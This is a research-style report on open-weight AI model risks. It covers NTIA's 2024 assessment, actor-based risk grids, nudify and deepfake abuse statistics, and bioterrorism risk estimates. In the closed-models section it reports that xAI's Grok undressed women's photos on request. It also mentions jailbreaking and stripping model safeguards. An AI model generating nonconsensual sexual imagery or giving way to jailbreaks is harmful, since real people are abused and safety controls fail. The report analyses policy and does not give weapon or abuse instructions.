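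NTIA said that capable groups that attack regularly have their own records and test systems, which they could use to fine-tune a model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had judged in January 2024 that in the near term AI would help only already capable attackers find and exploit software flaws. But NTIA thought that hackers with working methods might not bother to rebuild them around a new model.

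Less capable attackers had been getting better tools for years, and NTIA thought AI might only continue that trend. In the near term, it expected open weights to help attackers most with phishing and other ways of deceiving people. It also worried that more attacks could overwhelm the police, a danger many attackers can pose even if none becomes much more skilled.

There was little evidence about real attacks. CrowdStrike, a security company, had reported that criminals used Llama 2 to help write a tool for stealing employees' login details. Defenders were also adapting open-weight models, for example to detect attacks.

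This was more informative than treating all attackers alike, as Kapoor and colleagues had largely done in their cyber example. But NTIA concluded only that the risk was uncertain, when it could have given a separate answer for each type of attacker. On its own evidence, more phishing by people with little skill was fairly plausible in 2024, while a large gain for expert hackers was still a forecast.

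### Countries of concern

The few strong actors in the report are mainly "countries of concern", a US government term for rival states such as China. NTIA described several ways American open weights could help them.

In 2024 many American open-weight models were better than most closed models from other countries. A rival could use one without paying to train it and spend the savings on applications or staff. Its engineers could also learn from the model's design. CNAS told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models that performed about as well.

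A military could run a copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, even with a poor network connection and without the developer's knowledge. NTIA's list of possible uses included target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow this kind of work, but those chips are needed mainly for training, which anyone who downloads finished weights can skip.

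NTIA nevertheless called the marginal risk unknown. It did not know how much American models contributed to foreign military research, or how well a country would do with its own models instead. It expected the answer to differ from country to country.

NTIA also pointed out that hostile states used closed models. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. NTIA took this as a sign that adversaries might use closed models even when open-weight ones were available.

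OpenAI had concluded instead from the same case that it could disrupt the hackers only because they were using its service. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

OpenAI's reading is more convincing. GPT-4 was well ahead of any open-weight model at the time, so the hackers' choice shows that they wanted the better model, but not what they would choose if an open-weight model were equally good or what they did after losing their accounts. A state service that needs secrecy may value a private copy even if the model is somewhat less capable.

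The point about domestic models is stronger, but only for countries like China that could train their own large models. A poorer hostile state with no AI industry has worse alternatives, so an American release could add more to its capabilities than to China's, even though it would start from a lower level.

NTIA also saw benefits in foreign companies and governments building on American open-weight models. The United States would gain influence over technical standards, and developing countries would have less reason to adopt models from its rivals. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that supported open models. Restricting these models would therefore have harmed American diplomacy, though it might also have had a military benefit.

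The military argument for restrictions has weakened since then. By 2026 Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were publishing leading open-weight models, so withholding an American model would deprive China of less. In its comment, RAND had advised the government to consider which foreign developers could re-create an equally capable model before trying to control one.

### Sexual imagery and the remark about schoolchildren

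NTIA was most definite about sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It found that open-weight models increased the risk beyond that from closed models and older technology, because they let people make so many images so quickly. As in the example from Kapoor and colleagues, the people the models helped were individuals without photo-editing skills. Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, told NTIA that children were using such images to bully other children.

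These image generators were outside the report's scope. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 860 million parameters, and no open-weight text-to-image model had more than 10 billion. Under the second condition, a risk that arises equally from models below the cut-off is not marginal. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from smaller models, but its firmest finding of marginal risk still concerned software that its own test excluded. It later said that one weakness of restricting dual-use foundation models was that the restriction would not cover the generators people actually used for abuse.

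NTIA compared few and many actors most clearly in a passage on unforeseen effects. It described deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people) as a problem when a foreign agent can use them to disrupt an American election. But it considered the risk greater when "high school children everywhere can make a fake video of their classmates", reasoning that a technology has more effects, good and bad, as more people use it.

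This is a good argument about the abuse of private individuals. A foreign intelligence service has no reason to humiliate an ordinary teenager, but a classmate may have one, and there are millions of classmates. Open weights add to the expected harm mostly by increasing the number of attempts.

The argument is weaker for deepfakes in general, because its two examples, one about an election and one about bullying, differ in more than the number of actors. A single fake that changed the result of a national election could do more damage than many cruel videos, although most such attempts would presumably fail. A fairer comparison would have kept the harm the same, for example by comparing one foreign agency making political fakes with thousands of amateurs making them.

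NTIA was less worried about political fakes. It thought current open-weight models might not add much to the problem, since people could already make fakes with closed models. In January 2024, for example, someone used a closed voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden in calls that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. NTIA also reported that researchers disagreed about how much open weights would add to disinformation more broadly.

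### The decision grid

The appendix contains a worked example of how an agency could turn evidence about actors into a decision. In the example, AI models let more people create a weapon, and in smaller groups, which makes it more likely that someone inside the United States will build and use one. NTIA explicitly separated this risk from the risk that scientifically sophisticated actors will create new and more powerful weapons.

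An agency would first determine the least education someone would need to make the weapon using the model. It would then find out how hard the materials are to buy. NTIA suggested starting with red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model, and having specialists judge how useful that help was. The agency would use the two answers to find the matching cell in this grid.

| Where someone can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's graduate or hobbyist | Master's graduate | Specialist with a doctorate |
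|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers stand for what the agency could do:

- 0: nothing.
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for particular classes of model.
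- 2: restrict particular materials.
- 3: add security controls when customers fine-tune a closed model on certain kinds of data, such as biological data.

If a cell has several numbers, the agency would choose among them. NTIA gave the example of a model that lets someone with a specialised master's degree make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. In that case, the government should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials.

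The degrees in the top row are minimum requirements. If an average person can use the model to make the weapon, people with degrees presumably can too, so the number of possible attackers increases greatly from right to left. Restricting weights is an option in every cell for the average person and for the bachelor's graduate or hobbyist. It is an option in three of the four cells for the master's graduate, and in none for the specialist with a doctorate.

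The bottom row shows how much weight the grid gives to the number of people who could use the model. In that row, heavy regulation already makes the materials hard to get, so restricting them further would achieve little. The grid recommends doing nothing if only people with advanced degrees could use the model, but it still recommends restricting the model if an average person could, even though an average person would probably have more trouble than a scientist obtaining regulated materials.

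NTIA did not explain why restricting weights is never an option for the specialist. One possible reason is that few people have specialist degrees. Another is that specialists need a model less, because they could work out much of the information it would provide.

The grid doesn't include how much damage the weapon could do. This matters for the choice between many weak actors and a few strong ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has 260 million adults and 50,000 people with a relevant doctorate, and one person in a million in either group tries to build the weapon in a given year. The adults would make 260 attempts a year and the specialists 0.05. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds for the adults and one in ten for the specialists, the adults would succeed about once in four years and the specialists once in 200 years.

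The adults then succeed 52 times as often, so if both groups build the same weapon, it makes sense to worry about the adults first. But if a specialist's weapon did more than 52 times as much damage, the specialists would cause more expected harm. The grid would still rule out restricting weights because of them.

Treating this as NTIA's settled policy would be unfair, because NTIA presented the grid as an illustration of a method. It did not endorse particular thresholds or measures, and it said that subject-matter experts should maintain the real versions. It also said that evaluators might need several risk profiles. One could have covered expert teams and more destructive weapons, but the appendix contains only the profile about wider access.

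### How much the choice of actors mattered

The choice of actors probably made little difference to the recommendation against restrictions. NTIA's stated reason was a lack of evidence, which would have applied to almost any actor.

If NTIA had written only about expert biologists or only about rival states, it would most likely have called the risk unknown and recommended monitoring. There were no published evaluations of the tools the biologists were most likely to use, and NTIA would have had to estimate the value of open weights to military programmes that rival states keep secret.

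Sexual imagery is the exception. NTIA did find a marginal risk there, and the actors were ordinary individuals. But giving this harm more weight would hardly have led to restrictions on large models, because the harmful generators were small and already public. A law about future models with more than 10 billion parameters would not have covered them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) had told NTIA that the spread of smaller models would be much harder to control, if it could be controlled at all. A wider scope might instead have led NTIA to say more about hosting sites, apps and the people who distribute the images.

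NTIA's conclusion depended more on where it placed the burden of proof than on which actors posed the risk. It held that the government should require significant evidence of risk before restricting weights, and should act only when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. Someone who thinks developers should have to show that a powerful model is safe could read the same evidence and support restricting the next generation of models, whether they were worried about novices, experts or states.

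The US government had already restricted chip exports to slow military AI in countries of concern, based on a forecast rather than measured harm. NTIA discussed published weights as a way around those restrictions but did not consider the same forecast enough to justify restricting weights. The difference is defensible, since a ban on publishing weights would also affect American researchers and companies. But NTIA also discounted the risk from states because they could use closed or domestic models, and this part of its reasoning depended on which states it had in mind.

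The actors had a larger influence on what the government was supposed to watch for. An official who followed the grid would look for the point at which a model could help an amateur make a known weapon, but would have no comparable trigger for a model that helped a trained team make a worse one. So although NTIA took no overall view on whether many weak actors or a few strong ones were the greater danger, its only worked example was designed to detect the danger from many weak ones.

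### What the public comments argued

Supporters of open weights mostly argued that evidence of risk was lacking and that restrictions would do harm. The code-hosting company GitHub (2024) told NTIA that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. Databricks, a data and AI company, went further and said that the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks even for the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) compared the issue to past disputes about encryption and argued that restricting open models would not reduce the risk but would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness.

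CDT and others also argued that the First Amendment might protect the publication of weights as speech, as some courts had found for software code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein disputed that any such general right exists. If CDT is right, the government might lose in court whichever attackers it was trying to stop.

On the other side, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) stressed that publishing weights is irreversible and lets any actor use them, "no matter how malicious or incautious". This argument applies whether the danger comes from weak or strong actors. It also covers careless people who mean no harm, whom the usual division between novices and experts leaves out.

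Other commenters wanted a middle course. The risk researcher Anthony Barrett recommended staged release, in which developers publish the weights only if no substantial harm has appeared after a sufficient time. RAND suggested controlled access as a way to keep many of the benefits for researchers and small businesses while avoiding some of the risks.

Supporters and critics often relied on the same fact, that open weights let people with little money or expertise do things that only large companies could do before. Supporters described those people as start-ups, academics and small communities, while critics described them as criminals and terrorists. NTIA counted the wider range of users among both the main benefits of open weights and the main reasons for concern. It thought openness would probably increase both the benefits and the risks, and that it was too early to say which would increase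 more.

The public presentation was more favourable to open weights than this. In a fact sheet issued with the report, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as supporting wide availability of the key components of powerful models. The news site Nextgov interpreted the report similarly in *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*. IBM, which had submitted a comment in favour of open models, told Nextgov that the report should speed up investment in open-source AI.

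### After the order

The Biden administration continued to leave open weights unrestricted. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This cancelled no rule about open weights, because NTIA had only given advice. But it ended the order's requirement that developers of the largest models report safety test results to the government, which NTIA had cited as a step towards better evidence. That made it harder to do the monitoring that NTIA's case for waiting depended on.

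The administration set out its own policy in July 2025 in America's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to publish weights. Part of the justification was competition between countries, because American open models could become the standard for business and research worldwide. NTIA had listed much the same benefit a year earlier.

The plan kept some monitoring. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also called for assessments of models from rival countries. NTIA's new task was to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. As of July 2025, federal policy was to promote open weights while testing advanced models for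 dangerous abilities, with no stated threshold for restricting a release.

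## Sexual imagery made with open image models

Sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults are the best-documented harm from open-weight models. Both 2024 assessments found that open-weight models add to this risk. Most of the people responsible are low-capability actors. Since those assessments, researchers have counted the models these people download, the websites they visit and some of their victims.

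### Why open weights made a difference

Reddit users were already making fake nudes of famous women in 2017, and an "undressing" app had more than 95,000 active users by 2019, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian recount in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). But the early models generally required a lot of expertise, and the results were often unconvincing.

Open-weight image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux removed most of these obstacles. They run on a good home computer, where no company can refuse a request, and users can share versions adapted to depict a particular person.

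Businesses also use open-weight models. "Nudify" websites and apps turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, and their customers need no skill. Operators typically build these tools on models like Stable Diffusion or Flux, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Customers use somebody else's service, as they would with a closed model, but the operator does not want to refuse their requests, and the model's developer cannot cut the operator off.

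### Reports, victims and offenders

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that looks for child sexual abuse material online, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives a total of 4,512 for all of 2025. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a higher 2025 total of 8,029, but that includes videos, so it cannot be compared with the 2026 figure.

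These are counts of images, and IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that some creators make large sets showing the same child. IWF also counts reports that contain realistic AI material. These rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

The largest number comes from the United States, where companies and the public report suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). In 2025 NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI, up from 67,000 the year before. But Amazon sent 1.1 million of them after scanning its AI training data for known abuse images, and these reports contained nothing investigators could act on. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which looked at the reports from the first half of the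 year, Amazon said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the remaining reports. About 7,000 concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it, and 145,000 concerned people using AI to alter existing abuse files. Another 133,000 were too vague to show how anyone had used AI.

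Far fewer victims have been identified. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports more than 275 children for 2024 and 2025 together, and says that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says that children in the UK made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

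None of these figures is a count of offenders. One person can be behind many reports, and many victims never report anything.

### A few thousand makers and millions of downloads

There is better evidence about how the work is divided between people who share models and people who use them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, as of December 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded them, an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader.

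The researchers also examined about 2,000 adapted models on Civitai and Hugging Face more closely and found that 96% depicted women. Not everyone depicted was famous; one model tagged "Celebrity" was of an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

One person can download hundreds of models, so download counts don't measure how many people downloaded them. Hawkins and colleagues made no images, so they inferred sexual use from labels and descriptions. About 14.5% of the models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% had an explicitly sexual tag. These figures probably understate sexual use, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. The study also missed everything that people shared privately.

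One account had uploaded 975 models, while 1,397 accounts had uploaded one each. The other 1,400 or so accounts had uploaded about 93% of the total.

Few of these makers can have done it for money. Users had tipped them about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents per model. Civitai also let people pay for custom work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 such requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Typical payments were around $6. Only 323 requests were for depictions of real people, 24 of them explicit, and the busiest fifth of requesters posted 56% of the 323. ISD found that people who made images for others on the message board 4chan were rewarded mainly with admiration.

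Nudify sites are run for profit. One claimed to have paid $2.6 million in commissions to people who sent it customers. ISD found 181 sites, which together had about 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. That total overstates the number of abusers, because it counts someone who visits two sites twice and includes visitors to face-swap and photo-editing tools with innocent uses. ISD also identified at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator, so there are probably fewer operators than sites.

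The users seem to be fairly ordinary people. In the posts ISD read, they asked for fake nudes of girlfriends, former partners, relatives and a teacher, often to humiliate them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Many students may have heard of the same image, but there would still have to be cases at many schools to reach 15%.

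### Does acting against the makers help?

If users depend on a few makers of adapted models, stopping those makers should prevent a lot of abuse, but they are easy to replace. Adapting an image model takes so little skill that half of Civitai's uploaders did it only once, and an adapted model remains usable after its maker stops.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to new laws and pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a similar site, Tensor.Art, soon announced restrictions too, and that makers were running out of easy places to post their work.

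Users responded by organising an archive, copying the models before Civitai removed them and uploading more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban therefore did not eliminate the supply, but it probably made the models harder to find for people outside the community.

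Rules worked better when a site enforced them consistently. Civitai banned paid requests for depictions of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests afterwards. The site was stricter about sexual images of children. It said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model there designed to produce photorealistic images of minors.

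Nudify services have also survived most attempts to remove them. Ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Indicator also found more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools on Meta's platforms that year. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found over 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Each company removed more than two dozen, but new ones appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. By June, however, ISD could no longer find the apps it had found in March, so repeated enforcement seems to have had some effect.

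The new laws target different people. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, covers those who spread images and the platforms they use. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Minnesota targeted suppliers by banning nudification apps in May 2026. The UK has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse material, and in spring 2026 its government proposed making it a crime to supply nudification tools.

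It is too early to say how well these laws work. The traffic figures from Indicator and ISD end before the American removal duty began. IWF's count rose in the first half of 2026, but it measures how much material IWF found, and the total could grow even if a law deters some people.

The most promising targets may be the companies that nudify sites depend on. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, served 58% of the 181 sites in ISD's study. Together, Cloudflare and the hosting company Vercel served about three quarters. ISD saw no sign that such companies knew of their role. Operators could move to other providers, so one company acting alone would achieve little.

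Imperfect barriers can be worthwhile here because so many of the users are casual. A teenager who wants to embarrass a classmate may use a website that appears in a search but give up if the only option is to find an archived model and learn to run it.

### Images made with closed models

Closed models have produced this imagery too. The largest known case involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. Around the end of 2025, X users replied to women's photos by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok publicly posted the results. ISD found 428,000 posts asking for changes to women's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and April 2026. That figure is the number of requests, not images, and some of the requests were not sexual.

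On 9 January xAI limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them. xAI had been slow to act, but it could change the model for every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. Ding and colleagues mention that people have also used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis.

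These cases mean that open-weight models are responsible for only part of the harm. Their share is unclear because none of the counts above separates images by the model that made them, and ISD did not measure how many nudify tools use open-weight models. Reports to NCMEC could easily give the wrong impression of that share, because a company can report what people do on its own service, but nobody sees what people do with a private copy of a model until they share an image.

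The share also depends on what closed models allow. While Grok was generating undressed images of women for anyone who asked, many users didn't need an open-weight model. After xAI tightened its safeguards, open-weight models and the sites built on them mattered more to anyone who still wanted such images. Stricter closed models thus increase the marginal risk of open ones, even as total harm falls.

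### What carries over to other harms

The same division between makers and users could appear wherever the difficult part of a task can be put into a file. Skilled people who strip the safeguards from language models, for example, play a similar role to Civitai's uploaders. As with the image models, removing a popular model of any kind from one site is likely to leave copies on other sites and private computers.

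Novices are less likely to succeed at building a weapon than at making sexual images. An image generator produces the harmful image itself, and the user can see at once whether it worked and try again for free. Building a weapon takes a series of practical steps, and a novice may not notice a mistake until much later. If a task has ten steps and a novice has a 70% chance of getting each one right, the whole attempt succeeds less than 3% of the time. Fifteen million downloads of a model that gives advice about such a task would therefore be much weaker evidence of harm than the same number of downloads of adapted image models.

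Motives also differ. Someone who is briefly angry at a former partner or wants to be cruel to a classmate can make a fake image in a few minutes, whereas someone planning a biological attack would have to stay motivated through months of preparation.

Counts of past cases also predict future harm better for image abuse than for rare disasters, because no single fake image is likely to cause most of a year's harm.

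## Bioterrorism estimates for novices and experts

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a count of nine deaths from terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, including five from the anthrax letters of 2001. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so there is hardly any data for calculating the risk. Researchers have to combine rough models, expert surveys and laboratory trials that use harmless materials.

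### A model of lone attackers

The model covers individuals and groups of up to five people, not acting for a state or terrorist organisation, who make an infectious virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Luca Righetti of GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, chose them because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference.

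This leaves out the states and organised groups that people on the "few strong" side worry about most, as well as weapons that do not spread from person to person. Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. But the model does separate lone experts from lone novices.

It multiplies six numbers:

expected yearly deaths = people × chance of laboratory success × chance of success outside the laboratory × share who try in a year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

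The first number is how many people could afford the equipment, which costs at least $10,000. Righetti estimates there are about 150,000 such people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others.

The second number is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. The third number accounts for obstacles that a laboratory trial leaves out, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.

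Righetti then compares a scenario without further AI progress to one in which AI coaches people through the work. With coaching, 11% of STEM graduates can make the virus instead of 1%. Righetti assumes that an AI this capable would also help the other two groups, and that more people would try if success looked more likely.

| | Biology doctorates | STEM bachelor's graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
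| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, before | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success, with AI coach | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Success outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, before | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a year, with AI coach | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Share of total risk, before | 74% | 19% | 6% |
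| Share of total risk, with AI coach | 21% | 60% | 18% |

The last two rows come from multiplying the others. Before the AI coach, people with biology doctorates make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but about three quarters of the risk from lone attackers. With the coach, most of the risk comes from people without a biology doctorate, who account for nearly 90% of the increase. Most of these people are novices in virology, since a degree in physics or engineering doesn't teach it. In the model, then, most of the risk that AI adds comes from novices.

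To get totals, Righetti ran 100,000 simulations that drew each number from a range of plausible values. The ranges in brackets contain 90% of the results.

| | Before | With AI coach |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make and use the virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000) |

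The added 12,000 deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion, at the value that US government agencies put on a life saved. The 12,000 is an average, and in almost every year the actual number of added deaths would be zero. Righetti assumes that a released virus has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average.

The death figures seem to be medians of the simulations rather than averages, since multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750, nearly twice the reported 2,000. A few enormous simulated epidemics would raise the average above the median, so these figures are probably too low as measures of expected harm.

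With the central values in the table, the 10-point rise among STEM graduates would by itself roughly triple the risk of an epidemic. The sevenfold increase also depends on Righetti's assumptions that AI helps the other groups and that twice as many novices try. If the number of novices who try stayed the same, the added risk would be a little over half as large.

### Which assumptions matter most

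Because the model multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them for a group doubles that group's risk. The inputs that matter most are therefore the ones that Righetti could not narrow down. For STEM graduates, the ranges before the AI coach are:

| Input | Plausible range | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 million to 40 million | 4 |
| Laboratory success | 0.1% to 4% | 40 |
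| Success outside the laboratory | 10% to 70% | 7 |
| Would try in a year | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 100 |
| Chance of an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 |

The least certain inputs are how many people would try to cause an epidemic and how many people it would kill. Righetti attributes the wide range of the baseline result mainly to the motives of people with biology doctorates and to the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic. Trials can reduce uncertainty about laboratory success but cannot measure how many people want to cause an epidemic.

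Increases in skill and motive would raise expected deaths much more together than separately. If 10% of STEM graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one STEM graduate in a million tried each year and skill stayed the same, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. If both changes happened, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

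In a further scenario, AI or another technology also helps identify a more dangerous virus. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. The worse virus adds about three times as many deaths as the AI coach did, but only because so many people can already make one. If it multiplied the baseline of 2,000 deaths by the same factor, it would add only about 5,000.

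Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model. Their combined median estimate was 8,000 deaths a year with the AI coach, compared with Righetti's 14,000. The six experts alone estimated that the coach would raise deaths from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, a much smaller increase than Righetti's. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, which may have pulled their own closer, so their broad agreement is less reassuring.

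### The 2025 expert forecast

A larger group, who had not seen Righetti's estimates, forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The group consisted of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Righetti used their answers as one source for the model, so the two estimates are not independent.

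The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to do this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

The experts' median estimate was 1.25% for a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. This is lower than the 1.5% for a good test score, which is odd because the ability to make a virus is surely much closer to an attack. The experts may have assumed that an AI with such a score would also help trained people, or the forecasts may just be rough.

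In the scenario with capable non-experts, the experts estimated that the risk would fall to 0.4% if governments required safeguards on both AI models and DNA orders. The most advanced models would have to be closed and protected against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering harmful requests), and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk. The experts assessed closed weights and jailbreak protections together, so their estimates do not show how much keeping models closed would reduce the risk by itself.

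By their own forecast, the experts should have put the risk near 1.5% once o3 had passed the test. But when the same institute surveyed 77 forecasters in the second half of 2025, the median was again 0.3% (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The sample was different, and the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, forecasters seem to have given test scores less weight in practice than the first survey implied.

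### Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight models

Neither Righetti's model nor the 2025 forecast gives a separate figure for open weights. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. He was comparing this with a world that had no such open-weight models and where closed models had good safeguards.

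Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt thought the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points.

Greenblatt's total is about eight times Righetti's added 12,000 deaths, although Righetti estimates a larger increase in the chance of an epidemic, at 0.9 percentage points. The two disagree much more about how deadly an engineered epidemic would be than about how likely amateurs are to cause one. If each of Righetti's epidemics killed 30 million people, the AI coach would add about 270,000 deaths a year. If each of Greenblatt's killed 2.5 million, open-weight models would add about 8,000.

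Open weights also help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thought these effects probably reduced the risk of an AI takeover by enough to outweigh the deaths, but that the benefit was too uncertain to justify campaigning for releases. Someone less worried about a takeover could accept the estimate of 100,000 deaths and conclude that developers should keep such models closed.

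The estimate also assumes that closed models have good safeguards. Righetti's scenario assumes AI without further safeguards, which is closer to the situation with a downloaded model. But if people can trick closed models into giving the same help, an open-weight release adds fewer deaths than either figure.

### How many people would try?

One objection to all these estimates is that hardly anyone wants to kill indiscriminately. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and bombs and guns are easier to use than pathogens. A contagious disease could also kill the attackers' own supporters. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person.

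Righetti's model already assumes that the motive is extremely rare. Across all three groups, its rates imply that fewer than three people worldwide would spend at least a month on such a project each year, or about five with the AI coach. Someone who finds the estimate too high would have to argue that even these numbers are too high.

That is possible, because the evidence is thin. A database of terrorist plots contains 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and perhaps two of them suggest that a STEM graduate might have chosen to cause an epidemic. This implies a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year. Righetti also considered attempts to assassinate US presidents, which have happened about 0.1 times per million people a year, and chose a rate of 0.03 for STEM graduates. But public records miss plots that failed quietly. They contain about eight American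 cases involving the poison ricin this century, while some specialists told Righetti that the true number was above ten a year.

Even people with the motive may give up. Righetti estimates that of those who put in one month, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Most of the STEM graduates who would succeed without an AI coach would be people who persist for at least a year. An AI that helped only such people would add little. To make a substantial difference, it would have to let novices succeed within three to six months, before most lose interest.

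The objection lowers the estimate for novices more than for experts, because experts have less to learn and can finish sooner. But some risk from novices remains, since a very large population can include a few patient people.

### Trials of novices with and without AI

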